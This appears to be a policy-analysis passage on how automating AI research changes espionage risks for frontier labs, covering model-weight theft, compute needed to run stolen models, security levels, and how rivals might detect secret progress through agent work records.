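A foreign government could read the main finding in a newspaper and didn't need a spy to learn that Anthropic had sped up. But it could also infer from the redactions that the company had methods worth stealing. Openness about a lead can reduce the need for spying to detect it, while increasing the incentive to steal the methods behind it. A company that hid its progress entirely would avoid advertising those methods, but its rivals would have to guess how far it had got.

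As AI automates more research, model weights also become more valuable to steal compared with a list of the laboratory's latest techniques. Suppose a stolen training method would normally stay useful for a year before better ones replaced it. If research ran three times as fast, the method would last only four months, and the thief might spend much of that time getting it to work. A stolen model that can do research could keep producing new methods.

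A state that stole a model would still need a great deal of computing power to use it. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 a day of AI work at public prices, and the heaviest users, the top tenth, more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day in November. A state with a fifth of the developer's chips could run only about a fifth as many copies of the model. Delaney and Acharya argue that China's energy supply and willingness to build on a large scale could eventually outweigh this disadvantage.

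Model weights remain the hardest thing to steal because the files are large, and automation does not change that. In 2025, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2), which is not meant to stop a state. Theft may become harder, even as its value rises, if AI finds and repairs security flaws faster than attackers can use them, but it may become easier if AI agents with wide access are easy to mislead.

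How easily a rival state can detect secret AI progress depends on how far research has been automated. In 2026, hundreds of people at the laboratories could judge an internal model by using it, while thousands of AI agents recorded their own work. That probably makes a lead easier to detect than when a few researchers did the work by hand. If AI later replaces most of those people, human sources will become scarcer, understand less and report too late. A foreign intelligence service would then depend mainly on reading the agents' records, and an intruder who could reach those might also be close to reaching the model itself.
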